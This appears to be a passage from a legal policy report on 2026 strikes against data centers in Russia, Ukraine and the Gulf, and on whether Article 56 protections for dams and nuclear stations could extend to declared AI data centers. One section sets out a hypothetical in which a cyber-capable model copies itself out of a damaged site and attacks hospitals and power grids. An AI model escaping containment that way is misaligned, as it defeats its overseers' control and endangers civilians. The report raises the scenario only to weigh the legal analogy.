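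Russia's defense ministry usually named a military use for each site it hit. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from a Russian technology news site, collects the claims:

| Site | Use claimed by the Russian defense ministry |
|---|---|
| De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces |
| New-Telco | Exchanging the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic |
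| United DC | International communications for Ukraine's special services |
| Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | High-speed internet for the armed forces |
| Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| Dnipro | Communications and internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

If these claims are true, the sites that processed intelligence were military objectives. It is less clear whether supplying internet access made a site a military objective. Soldiers use the same networks as everyone else, so this use might not meet the International Law Association's stricter standard. CNews cites only the ministry as its source for these claims. The ministry was even vaguer about the strike on MKM Telecom. It described the strike as one of a series meant to disrupt the logistics and communications of Ukraine's armed forces, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports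 Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*.

Ukraine gave several reasons for its campaign. According to mitk.am, the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. Some commentators also expected them to silence Russian networks of automated accounts, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that the internet company Cloudflare found the bot traffic had moved to other hosts. The Russian armed forces may well have used Yandex's servers, given how much of the country's computing the company runs, but this is not evidence that they used the sites at Sasovo, Kaluga or Vladimir.

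Observers also saw an economic motive. The title of UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war* relays the New York Times' description. NDTV adds that the United States was pressing Ukraine to stop hitting Russian energy infrastructure, which made data centers an attractive alternative. An economic motive would be a poor legal argument for the strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, which discusses earlier Ukrainian attacks on a Russian online retailer, draws on a primer by Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict. In Schmitt's account, attackers must judge each target individually, not by its company, sector or network, and economic and psychological gains do not count as military advantage. On this reading, Yandex's importance to the Russian economy does not determine whether a particular building is a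 lawful target.

Lawyers therefore had to argue about facts that the attackers had not disclosed. Ukraine said that the warehouses it had bombed supplied drone parts, and Just Security concluded that they were lawful targets if this was true. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict quoted by mitk.am, also said that the legality of a strike depends on what the attacker knows about the site's military use. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said the strikes probably violated the law. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, October 29, 2026) examines four legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) discusses the defenders, whose peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians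 in a war.

The strategist Phillips O'Brien, who is more interested in results, expects governments to regard data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on (OBrien, 2026, *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*). He may be right about what governments will believe. But attacking a target can be effective without being lawful, and the Yandex strikes were effective partly because so many civilians depended on the company.

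### Retaliation

Ukraine also justified its strikes by pointing to Russia's. According to NDTV, President Zelensky said in a speech that Ukraine was hitting Yandex in return for attacks on its own data centers. A senior official told mitk.am's source anonymously that Ukraine had wanted to show the Russians it could do the same.

Russia's earlier strikes do not strengthen the legal case for attacking the Yandex sites. Article 52 of the Protocol, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that one side commits to make the other obey the law again. If the Yandex sites were civilian, Russia's strikes did not make it lawful to attack them. If they were military objectives, Ukraine could attack them whether or not Russia had struck first, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. Zelensky's speech may have been an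 appeal to fairness rather than a claim of reprisal in the legal sense.

States outside the Protocol have more legal freedom to carry out reprisals. The United States has not accepted the Protocol's full ban on them, and it is less settled whether customary law forbids reprisals against civilian objects in general. A rule protecting declared AI data centers would therefore have to forbid reprisals against them explicitly. Otherwise a single attack, or a false accusation of one, could be used to justify reprisals against every declared site on the other side.

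The bargain relies partly on the fear of retaliation, but a ban on reprisals makes that threat unlawful. The parties would need another way to respond to violations, such as suspending inspections or imposing sanctions. They might also privately expect a victim to retaliate anyway, which would preserve some deterrence but undermine the rule.

The strikes between Russia and Ukraine give little reason to rely on retaliation to deter attacks on data centers. Russia hit Datagroup eleven days after the first Yandex strike and was still attacking data centers in December. It might have attacked more of them if Ukraine had not responded, so the evidence is weak. But Russia had more to lose from an exchange of strikes on data centers and continued anyway, perhaps because it cared more about other targets in the war.

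### What a declaration of use would have changed

The 2026 attacks did not weaken the claim that ordinary law allows attacks on a data center with military users. Lawyers who criticized the strikes mostly questioned whether the sites had such users. A declaration of use would address that question directly, but its effect would have varied widely between attacks.

The sites' locations were hardly secret, since Fire Point could name the industrial park in Kaluga and the design capacity of its data center, but outsiders did not know who the customers were. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at the University of California, told iDNES.cz's source that data centers carry no label showing that they hold military data.

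If the UAE had declared the two Amazon sites free of military work and inspectors had confirmed it, Iran could not have claimed that it was trying to identify their role, and other governments would have found it much easier to condemn the strikes. The July justification might still have applied, because it relied more on Amazon's relationship with the US military than on anything inside the building. If the sites were running American military AI, a truthful declaration would have given Iran the evidence it lacked.

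A declaration would have been less useful for many of the Ukrainian sites. Russia accused several of them of carrying military communications, and a company that runs an internet exchange would struggle to promise that no soldier's messages pass through it. A site that only trains AI models has fewer users and a narrower purpose, so its owner could make a more credible declaration. That is an advantage for an AI agreement, although the 2026 attacks provide no example of such a site.

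Yandex's supercomputers at Sasovo come closest to the AI data centers this report considers. Proof that Sasovo did only civilian work would have strengthened the case that the attack was unlawful, but Ukraine would still have wanted to retaliate or put pressure on the Russian economy. The same problem would arise wherever an attacker wants to destroy a data center because it is valuable to civilians.

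Whether states would keep a promise to spare declared data centers remains largely untested, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine had made no promise about data centers as a class. Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the Protocol's general ban on attacking civilian objects, but both still targeted data centers. The Russian ministry did allege a military use for most of the sites Russia hit, which suggests that it saw some value in appearing to follow the rule. It could make the same accusation against an inspected site, but Ukraine could then cite the inspectors' findings as well as the owner's denial.

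## How Additional Protocol I protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

Article 56 of the Protocol forbids some attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations even when an army is using them. Military use, which lawyers mostly argued about after the 2026 strikes on data centers, therefore does not settle whether an enemy may attack these installations. Article 56 is the main example behind the second premise, that the law can protect a military objective.

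The ICRC explains the treaty in *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann 1987). Most of the contributors attended the negotiations of 1974 to 1977 in the ICRC's delegation, so the commentary is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but it does not bind states.

### When Article 56 forbids an attack

Suppose an army drives ammunition every night across a hydroelectric dam upstream of a town of 40,000 people. The traffic makes the dam a military objective, so under the ordinary rules an enemy could breach it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the ammunition. Drowning thousands of people would rarely pass that test, but an attacker who thought the war depended on the supply route might claim it did.

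Article 56(1) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, "even where these objects are military objectives", if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe losses among civilians. Michael Schmitt calls this an absolute standard, whereas proportionality is a relative one (*Attacking Dams*, Lieber Institute, 2022). Unless one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 applies, no amount of military advantage makes such an attack lawful.

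The word "may" in Article 56 sets a low threshold. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, but under Article 56 a release need only be objectively foreseeable. Schmitt relies here on a commentary by three participants in the negotiations, who recalled that the drafters chose "may" over "is likely" for this reason. He does not think the word covers every conceivable possibility. Zeith and Giorgou, two ICRC legal advisers, take a stricter view in *Dangerous forces* (2022), where they hold that the attacker must establish that the attack cannot have these consequences.

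The two readings could lead to different results if the attacker used a small weapon against the trucks on the dam. In Schmitt's view, Article 56 does not apply to weapons that are unlikely to cause a breach, even if they would kill many civilians at the dam itself. Only the ordinary rules would protect those people. On the ICRC advisers' reading, the attacker would first have to show that the weapon could not break the dam.

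The treaty does not define "severe" losses. The Commentary calls the concept a matter of common sense and lists factors such as the terrain and how close people live. British bombers breached the Möhne and Eder dams in Germany during the Second World War and killed about 1,300 people, which Schmitt treats as an undeniable case of severe losses. A dam in a remote valley with nobody downstream would have no immunity under Article 56. For a nuclear power station, Zeith and Giorgou would also count people who die of radiation illness years later or from eating contaminated food.

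Damage to property alone does not trigger the ban. Schmitt infers this from the text, which mentions losses among the civilian population but not damage to civilian objects. If the flood would destroy a thousand empty houses and kill nobody, the attacker would still have to weigh the loss of the houses under the proportionality rule, as in any other attack.

Paragraph 1 also covers other military objectives at or near the installation. If the army parks artillery beside the dam, its enemy may not attack the guns in a way that might break the dam and drown people. This part of the rule is easy to exploit because it gives guns near a reactor some protection that guns in an open field lack.

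### How an installation loses its immunity

Under paragraph 2, an installation loses its special protection only if it gives "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam or dyke loses protection only if it is also being used for something other than its normal function. For a nuclear power station, only support in the form of electric power counts.

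The Commentary's example for a dam is a road across the top that becomes an essential route for troops. The ammunition trucks in the hypothetical case probably meet the first test, since they cross every night, carry a large share of the front's supplies and deliver them to units in combat. But if the enemy can crater the road on either bank, breaching the dam is not the only feasible way to stop the trucks, so the dam keeps its immunity.

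Supplying electricity seldom meets the test. According to Zeith and Giorgou, who follow the Commentary, a nuclear station does not give direct support merely by feeding a general grid on which the army relies. Supplying arms factories does not count either. Even if a station powered military operations directly, an attacker might be able to cut the supply by disabling power lines, or might first issue a warning with a time limit.

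The protection of a hydroelectric dam that powers a military base is less clear. Generating electricity is arguably part of the dam's normal function, in which case the dam itself would stay immune. But an attacker might argue that the powerhouse is a separate military objective nearby, so its protection would depend on the rule for nearby objectives, which has no condition about normal function.

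These conditions are much harder to meet than the ordinary definition of a military objective, which an army could satisfy by renting a small part of a building. Meeting them does not by itself make an attack lawful. Under paragraph 3, the attacker must still take all practical precautions against a release, and civilians keep their ordinary protection. Zeith and Giorgou find it difficult to imagine a proportionate attack that spreads radioactive contamination. The Commentary would leave the decision to attack to the highest levels of command.

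Paragraph 4 bans reprisals against the installations and the military objectives that paragraph 1 covers.

Article 85 makes some of these attacks grave breaches, which are war crimes whose suspects parties must prosecute or hand over to another state for trial. The attacker must act willfully, know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and cause death or serious injury. Whether harm is excessive depends on the expected military advantage, which Article 56 does not weigh against civilian losses. A commander could therefore violate Article 56 for a great military gain without committing this crime.

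Additional Protocol II, adopted the same year, covers some civil wars. Its Article 15 repeats the ban on attacking the three kinds of installation and contains no exceptions.

### Duties of the side that holds the site

The defender's obligations are weaker than the attacker's. Under paragraph 5, parties must only "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near a protected installation. Zeith and Giorgou acknowledge that this is not an absolute prohibition but add that the general duty to protect civilians still applies. If the defender puts guns there anyway, the enemy may attack them at the risk of releasing dangerous forces only if the guns meet the strict conditions of paragraph 2.

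The defender may also guard the site, but its forces there may fight only to repel attacks on the installation, and their weapons must be suited only to that purpose. The Commentary refers to guards with light weapons and, against air attack, anti-aircraft guns. The gunners may fire at aircraft coming to bomb the plant but not at aircraft flying over to another target, and the Commentary says that telling them apart could be very difficult. An enemy may not attack a guard force that keeps to these limits, even if the attack would not risk releasing dangerous forces.

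Paragraph 6 of Article 56 urges states to agree on additional protection for these installations. One possibility is a demilitarized zone under Article 60, which the parties agree not to attack or use for military purposes. They can set up the zone in peacetime and specify how it will be supervised. If one side commits a material breach, the zone loses its protection, but Article 56 still applies to the installation.

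In 1954 the ICRC proposed rules that included immunity agreements for dams. Governments did not adopt the rules, and they considered such agreements impractical, especially once a war had begun. Paragraph 6 is milder and does not oblige anyone to make an agreement. It covers only objects containing dangerous forces, so states that wanted to protect something else would need a separate treaty.

Under paragraph 7, a state may mark a protected installation with three bright orange circles in a row, but an unmarked dam has the same immunity. The Commentary suggests that a state also send its enemy a list of the sites and their locations through the ICRC or another intermediary. Misusing the sign can be a grave breach.

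Article 56 requires much less openness than the protected-status proposal. The owner does not have to report anything or admit inspectors to receive immunity, and outsiders can usually recognize a dam by sight.

### What the negotiators left out

The list of protected installations is closed, as the negotiators intended. According to the Lieber Institute article, several states tried and failed to add others, such as oil storage facilities. A factory that might release toxic chemicals therefore has only ordinary protection. The ICRC recommends applying the same rules to chemical plants and refineries, but the recommendation is not binding. The list also omits research reactors and uranium enrichment plants, and a Völkerrechtsblog contributor who wants to extend the rule to other nuclear facilities calls Article 56 "underinclusive".

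The list is probably short because the rule is strict. Adding a type of site to an absolute ban means an air force can no longer attack it even when the ordinary rules would allow it. Oil storage is a very common target, so protecting it would have restricted the negotiating states' military operations far more than protecting dykes did.

The ICRC's draft made it forbidden to "attack or destroy" the installations, according to Project Expedite Justice, a legal nonprofit, but the final text refers only to attacks. Schmitt explains that the drafters made this change deliberately, so that a state could still breach its own dam to flood the path of an invading army, as the traditional laws of war had allowed. Some scholars infer that a party may do whatever it likes to any dam it controls, an argument that became important in Ukraine in 2023.

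### States that kept the option to attack

Some parties accepted Article 56 with qualifications. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it could not promise absolute protection to installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort, or to the forces defending them. It said it would take due precautions against severe civilian losses and launch direct attacks only if authorized at a high level of command. France made a similar declaration when it joined in 2001.

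"War effort" is broader than the treaty's exception. A nuclear station that powers an arms factory contributes to the war effort, but it does not directly support military operations under the Commentary's interpretation. The two countries have therefore formally kept more freedom to attack than paragraph 2 allows.

NATO planners had wanted to avoid such differences. A formerly confidential paper on the Protocol described it as militarily important for the allies to agree on how to interpret each article. They did not agree, and the largest ally, the United States, never joined the Protocol.

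The United States has long objected to Article 56 in particular. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said the military expected many situations in international wars where it would be important to destroy parts of an electric grid, including nuclear or hydroelectric stations. The US Law of War Manual maintains this position and permits attacks on installations containing dangerous forces if the attacks comply with the ordinary rules. It also suggests extra precautions, such as waiting for weather that would limit the spread of dangerous material.

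The American government was willing to accept an even stricter ban in civil wars. When it sent Protocol II to the Senate in 1987, it recommended no reservation to Article 15, because it thought it would have less need to attack dams, dykes and nuclear power stations in internal conflicts. It could evidently accept an absolute rule when it expected to give up little militarily. A promise to China not to attack its most valuable data centers would apply in the kind of war in which the United States has been least willing to accept such limits.

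Customary law does not fill this gap. In *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, an ICRC study of custom, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) found only that attackers must take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. The rule implies that attacks on such works can be lawful when they are military objectives. In the first part of *Attacking Dams*, Schmitt concludes that this duty probably exists but adds little, since he can hardly imagine an attacker taking reasonable care around a dam without also taking particular care.

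The ordinary rules can still restrain an attacker, as they did in the Vietnam War. North Vietnam placed anti-aircraft guns and missiles on the dykes and dams around Hanoi and Haiphong. American officials concluded that bombing them with ordinary explosives would be disproportionate because it could kill several hundred thousand civilians. President Nixon eventually approved strikes with antipersonnel bombs only, which could hit the gun crews without doing much damage to the dykes. This account comes from W. Hays Parks, a military lawyer who later blamed defenders for most civilian casualties, so it may be biased toward the American side. It still supports the American claim that proportionality can prevent the worst attacks without an absolute ban.

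The second premise therefore holds only in a limited form. Parties to the Protocol have agreed to spare certain military objectives in wars with one another, though Britain and France qualified their agreement.

### The record at dams

On March 26, 2017, US forces bombed the Tabqa dam on the Euphrates, the largest in Syria, while their Syrian allies were trying to take it from ISIS. One bomb went through five floors, according to witnesses cited in the New York Times investigation *A Dam in Syria Was on a ‘No-Strike’ List* (Philipps, Khan and Schmitt, 2022). Equipment failed, the reservoir began to rise, and local authorities used loudspeakers to tell people downstream to flee. One weapon, a bunker-buster carrying about 550 pounds of explosive, did not explode. Experts believed the dam might have failed if it had.

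Article 56 did not apply, because the United States is not a party to the Protocol and was fighting an armed group, not a state. Customary law governed the strike. The dam was on a military no-strike list, but a special operations unit reportedly called in the strike through an emergency self-defense procedure that bypassed the usual approval. In *Damned If You Do*, Schmitt and Montazzoli (2022) regard the list as legally irrelevant, because it was an internal administrative record and hitting a listed site is not in itself a violation. A list has legal force only if states have agreed to it, as India and Pakistan have for their nuclear installations.

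If Article 56 had applied, the strike would have been hard to defend, since a breach of the dam seems to have been foreseeable. But the article might not have restrained the unit. The dam was already on the American no-strike list, and the unit got around that restriction by using the emergency procedure.

Turkey and the Syrian militias it supports attacked another Euphrates dam, Tishreen, for weeks in the winter of 2024–25, while Kurdish-led forces held it. Turkey is not a party to the Protocol. The ICRC reminded the combatants that dams have special protection, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, which called the statement "vaguely-written".

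The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine is a better test, because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I. The dam, in the Russian-occupied part of the Kherson region, broke open on June 6, 2023. The flood displaced tens of thousands of people (Dannenbaum 2023, *What International Humanitarian Law Says About the Nova Kakhovka Dam*). On the day of the breach, Milanovic (2023), in *The Destruction of the Nova Kakhovka Dam and International Humanitarian Law*, described the circumstances as unclear. Russia, whose forces controlled the dam, denied responsibility and blamed Ukraine.

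If either side shelled or bombed the dam, Article 56 applied, and losses from a flood on that scale were easy to foresee. If Russian soldiers set off explosives inside it, Russia could argue that they had destroyed a dam under their own control, not attacked it. That argument seems weak. The drafters preserved a state's freedom to flood its own land, but this was a Ukrainian dam. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, wherever they take place, and flooding Ukrainian territory to hinder Ukrainian troops fits that definition. Other rules, including those on water supplies, food and the environment, might apply even if Article 56 did not.

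In 1993 Serb forces detonated explosives inside the Peruća dam in Croatia. Crimes of War's *Dangerous Forces* says this looks like a violation of the laws of war, but that the exceptions in Article 56 can sometimes make such an act lawful.

Nobody can say exactly which rule was broken at Kakhovka without knowing who destroyed the dam and how. But if the destruction was deliberate, the ban failed in the situation it was written for. The side responsible could deny it, and once the dam was gone, no response by the other side could restore what the rule protected.

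### The record at nuclear power stations

Article 56 also applies to the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Russian troops seized it in March 2022 after a firefight on the site. Shells and drones have struck it since then, and Russia and Ukraine blame each other. The plant stopped producing electricity in September 2022, but its reactors and spent fuel still need cooling, and the pumps that cool them need power from outside the plant.

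The exception for nuclear stations cannot justify an attack on the Zaporizhzhia plant while it supplies no electricity. The occupying Russian forces pose a harder problem. In September 2022 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Russian military trucks in two of the turbine halls. Russia is only required to try to keep such objects away from the plant. Ukraine may not attack them if that might release radioactive material and cause severe civilian losses, unless they regularly, significantly and directly support military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

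The 2022 firefight is a strong candidate for a violation, but proving one is difficult. Yale Law School researchers examined testimony about a nuclear plant where Russian forces had operated, including descriptions of shooting there, and found that it did not show how the shots might have released dangerous radiation and caused severe losses. Although the treaty sets a low threshold, a prosecutor must still show that a particular shot could have reached something dangerous.

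It is uncertain whether the rule restrained anyone at Zaporizhzhia. It did not stop Russia from taking the plant by force or stationing troops there. Since then, neither side has claimed a right to attack the reactors, and both deny having attacked them, which suggests they think being known to violate the rule would harm them. But a large release of radioactive material would hurt both Russia and Ukraine, so they had strong reasons to avoid one even without a treaty.

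Article 56 did not apply in the June 2025 war involving Iran, Israel and the United States, because none of them is a party to the Protocol. During the war, an Israeli military spokesman announced that Israel had struck Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power station, on the Gulf coast. The military then called the announcement a mistake.

The danger was greater in 2026. On the evening of March 17, a projectile hit the grounds of the Bushehr plant, according to Iran's report to the IAEA. Qazinform's *IAEA urges restraint amid strikes on Iran’s Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Rosatom, the Russian state company that built the reactor, said the strike landed near the meteorological office, close to the operating unit, and that about 480 Russians were still at the site. There were no reports of damage or injuries. Satellite images from April 5 showed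 another impact 75 meters from the perimeter, but no damage to the plant, according to Report's *IAEA* (2026).

Fighting between the United States and Iran resumed in the summer. Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reports that on July 10 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had confirmed attacks near the Bushehr plant but no direct attack on it. A week later Al Jazeera reported that US strikes had damaged the plant. Iranian state television denied this in Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026). The denial is somewhat credible because Iran could have used such damage against the United States, although it also had reason to avoid alarming people near the plant.

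The reactor apparently survived months of nearby strikes without the protection of Article 56. Customary law required the attackers to take particular care, and they may have done so. They also had other reasons to spare the reactor, including the presence of Russian staff and the risk of radioactive fallout over Gulf states that host American forces. Because self-interest and the law both favored restraint, it is hard to tell how much the law contributed.

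That self-interest does not protect an unfinished plant. On July 19 Iran's atomic energy agency accused the United States of attacking the construction site of the Darkhoveyn nuclear power station, according to Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026). The agency said the attack violated international law and that the site was peaceful and monitored under IAEA safeguards. If the account is accurate, the legal complaint would have to rest on the site's status as a civilian object. A plant under construction presumably holds no nuclear fuel, so Article 56 would not have protected it even if both countries had been parties to the Protocol.

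## Is a data center like a dam or a reactor?

The third premise of the case for protected status is that the reasons for sparing dams and nuclear power stations also apply to declared AI data centers. Those reasons mostly concern the water or radioactive material that bombing would release, so an AI data center raises much the same difficulty as the unfinished plant at Darkhoveyn.

Suppose the 100-megawatt site has no army tenant and serves no banks or hospitals. It only trains AI models, on about 70,000 H100 chips. An AI agreement would mainly concern large sites like this one, so a ground for protection that does not cover it is of limited use.

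### What an attack would release

A dam or nuclear power station usually contains a dangerous force that an attack may release, killing many civilians. The installation also usually serves mainly civilians. The Protocol does not make civilian service a condition of protection, but the exceptions in Article 56 assume it, because they treat direct military support as unusual.

The training site contains diesel, batteries and plastics. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), conservatively estimates that attackers had struck data centers 27 times by October 17, 2026. CEOBS, the nonprofit that warned about heavy metals and dioxins, criticizes coverage of the attacks for ignoring pollution. It also says that data centers often stand in populated areas, whereas Moffet and Travers place most of them in less populated industrial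 zones. Both could be right, since the term "data center" covers a server hall in Kyiv as well as a remote campus.

Two days of diesel for the training site's generators would be a little over a million liters. Smoke from burning that much fuel could make neighbors ill. But the states that negotiated the Protocol refused to add oil storage to the list in Article 56, and one large tank at an oil terminal can hold many times as much.

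Attacks on data centers harm civilians mainly by cutting off services, and that harm can be severe. India cut off the internet in Kashmir, a region of seven million people, for eight months from August 2019. Hutchins (2020), in *Safeguarding Civilian Internet Access During Armed Conflict*, reports that the shutdown hampered doctors who wanted to consult specialists, stopped pharmacies from ordering medicine and froze digital banking. The local chamber of commerce estimated losses of more than $1.4 billion in the first five months. Patients may well have died as a result of the shutdown, but such deaths are scattered and hard to trace.

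Even deaths traceable to the attack would not fit Article 56, which covers losses caused by the release of a dangerous force. When a hospital loses its records, patients are harmed because a service has stopped working. Destroying the training site would not even interrupt service, at least at first, because people would go on using finished models that run elsewhere. The owner would lose about $2 billion worth of chips and the next model, and on Schmitt's reading damage to property does not trigger the ban.

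If the site trains commercial models, it may well meet the test of civilian function. But the condition about normal function would not work for data centers. A military supply road across a dam is clearly outside the dam's normal function, whereas a data center's normal function is computing for whoever pays. The same chips can run a model that picks targets or one that detects bank fraud, so an army could rent the whole site without changing its function.

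Adding data centers to the list would also not protect their ability to operate, which is what their owners care about. Article 56 protects the people downstream or downwind. An enemy with lawful grounds to cut a nuclear station's power lines may do so if no radioactive material escapes. Mint points out that damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data center even if its servers survive, so an enemy could shut down a listed site by hitting its transformers, and Article 56 would not prohibit it.

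### If the danger is the AI itself

If Scher and colleagues are right about the risk from superhuman AI, the danger comes from letting the training site keep running. Bombing a dam causes a flood, but bombing the site halfway through a training run would prevent the model from being completed. This reverses the analogy with Article 56, and an attacker could claim to be protecting civilians. That claim would not make the strike lawful, because the law forbids attacks on civilian objects whatever the motive. But if stopping the training run protects civilians, the humanitarian reason for giving the site more protection than other civilian objects no longer applies.

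The most serious reply is that a finished model can be dangerous too, and that the building may help contain it. Suppose the site has produced a model that is extremely good at breaking into computer systems. The developer runs it only on machines there, encrypts the weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), restricts outside connections and has staff monitor it. A missile then knocks out half the campus. The staff flee, the monitoring fails while some servers stay up on backup power, and a technician opens an outside connection to rescue the company's work. The model copies itself through that connection, or thieves carry off the storage drives. The model is then used to attack hospitals and power grids, or does so on its own.

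In this scenario, an attack can release a model that could kill civilians, but only if the model is finished and on site, enough equipment survives, the weights get out in usable form, and whoever ends up with them has computers that can run them. A strike also makes most of these conditions less likely, since fire destroys drives and a model can't run without power. Containment depends mostly on software and staff, which can also fail in peacetime, and how much a strike would add to that risk is speculative. No model is known to have escaped because of the 2026 strikes, but the sites were not known to hold models of this kind.

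Schmitt's reading of "may" in Article 56 probably does not cover this scenario. Zeith and Giorgou's stricter reading is more likely to cover it, because an attacker could not easily prove that a model will stay where it is.

A state that made this argument about its own data center would have to announce that the building holds a model that could kill many people if it got out, which would give a rival another reason to want it destroyed. If the state belonged to an agreement that capped training, a compliant site presumably would not contain such a model, so the announcement would come close to admitting a violation.

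### A data center beside a nuclear power station

Article 56 may already protect data centers built next to nuclear power stations. AI companies have a reason to build there because they want large, steady supplies of electricity. Suppose a data center stands 400 meters from a working reactor near a city of half a million people. The country is at war, its army runs targeting models in one of the data center's halls, and both sides are parties to the Protocol.

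The army's work makes the hall a military objective. Elsewhere, only the ordinary rules would limit an attack on it, but here Article 56 also protects it because it is near a nuclear station. A heavy missile that strays 400 meters could hit the plant itself. An attack could also disrupt the plant's outside power, which reactors need for cooling even when they are shut down, as at Zaporizhzhia. A data center that draws its electricity from a nuclear station may share a switchyard with it, and a fire there could leave the reactor dependent on its emergency generators.

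A small drone aimed at the far end of the data center is much less likely to cause a radioactive release. Schmitt's reading would probably allow the strike, subject to the ordinary rules, while the two ICRC advisers would first want the attacker to establish that the reactor would be safe. The attacker might cite the impact near Bushehr in April, which left the plant undamaged.

The data center could still lose this protection under the exception in paragraph 2. Running targeting models every day probably counts as regular, significant and direct support, but an attack also has to be the only feasible way to end that support. The army cannot use the data center without its data cables, and the enemy may be able to cut them several kilometers away. Training a military model for next year can make a site a military objective, according to Just Security, but such training is hard to call direct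 support of operations. A site that trains military models beside a reactor may therefore have stronger protection from bombing than almost any other data center that does military work.

The same article requires states to try to avoid putting military objectives near nuclear stations. Building a purely civilian data center there does not conflict with that duty, but letting the army move in later does. The law then protects an arrangement that states are supposed to avoid, and the city's residents bear the risk, because the army's presence gives the enemy a reason to fire at something next to a reactor.

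Powering a data center could also weaken the reactor's own immunity. Supplying a data center that trains models looks similar to supplying an arms factory, which does not remove a nuclear station's protection. A dedicated line to a data center that selects targets for troops in combat is closer to direct support, although the enemy could usually end that support by cutting the line instead of attacking the reactor.

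Co-location is a poor model for an AI agreement. The protection it offers depends on distance, wiring and the choice of weapon, and a secret military data center would be protected as much as a declared one. The protection would not bind the United States either.

### Food, water and hospitals

If the real harm is lost services, a better starting point may be Article 54 of the Protocol, which protects "objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population". States may not attack, destroy, remove or render them useless in order to deny civilians their sustenance. The article lists examples "such as" crops, drinking water installations and irrigation works, so its list is open, unlike the one in Article 56.

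Hutchins, a US Navy lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considers whether the internet could qualify. He thinks it would be a stretch to call it sustenance, which traditionally means food and drink, but he sees a case for calling it indispensable, because companies manage the distribution of food and medicine online. One could make the same case for a data center that runs a city's water system. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that the protection of indispensable objects must also cover the data and digital infrastructure essential to their functioning.

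The argument is weakest on the requirement of purpose, because an enemy who bombs the data center to stop the army's image analysis is not trying to deny civilians water. The ICRC's study of customary law states a broader ban without that requirement, but Hutchins treats whether the requirement applies as disputed.

Article 54 has an exception for objects that directly support military action, but the enemy still may not attack them if doing so can be expected to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. Military advantage cannot outweigh that harm, just as it cannot outweigh severe losses under Article 56. If losing a data center would shut off a city's water for weeks, this limit arguably protects the building even when it has an army tenant.

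Part of Article 54 also binds states that have not joined the Protocol. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which settled claims from the war between those countries, concluded that the ban on attacking drinking water installations to deny civilians their sustenance had become customary law. It noted that the United States accepted a customary rule against deliberately destroying indispensable objects for such a purpose.

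None of this supports protecting the training site, because nobody goes without water when a training run stops. Its owner could bring it closer to qualifying under the rule by hosting the city's water software there, but that would use the water supply to shield the chips.

Data centers that serve hospitals have a stronger claim to protection than those that serve banks. Hospitals have special protection, which banks lack, and it can extend to the data they rely on. France takes this view, and Zhou reports that international discussions have recognized the same principle. SMEX warns that hospitals without patient records could make medication errors or miss surgeries, with potentially fatal results.

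Dependence on a particular building can also end quickly. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers resumed work in other regions. A hospital that keeps a working copy of its records abroad depends less on the local data center, which weakens the building's claim to protection. Such backups are good for patients, but they make dependence an unstable basis for a permanent status.

### Existing calls for protection

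People who have called for the protection of data centers mostly appeal to these civilian services. Hutchins makes the most concrete proposal, a new emblem, like the red cross, for critical routers, data storage centers, internet service providers, domain name registries and cables. Operators would put it on the roofs and walls of buildings that house server farms. An enemy could target a marked building only if someone had shown that it was aiding the other side and senior military leaders made the decision. The attacker would also have to take all feasible precautions, such as cutting a cable outside the building instead of destroying the servers.

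Requiring proof would have made Iran's March strikes harder to defend. But "aiding" is a low standard, and a data center that rents servers to an army would meet it. The emblem would mostly add procedure and a visible warning to the protection that civilian objects already have. A training site might qualify as a server farm, but the emblem is meant to keep civilians online, and they would stay online without the site.

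The ICRC has concentrated on applying existing rules. Zhou writes that military use does not always turn digital infrastructure into a military objective, and that states should prepare in peacetime, for instance by separating military components from civilian ones. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a first draft of a document on these questions on April 1, 2026, and planned to finish it by the end of the year. It is meant to record a shared understanding of existing law, not to create a new protected class. The ICRC is also working on a digital emblem, but for medical services and humanitarian organizations.

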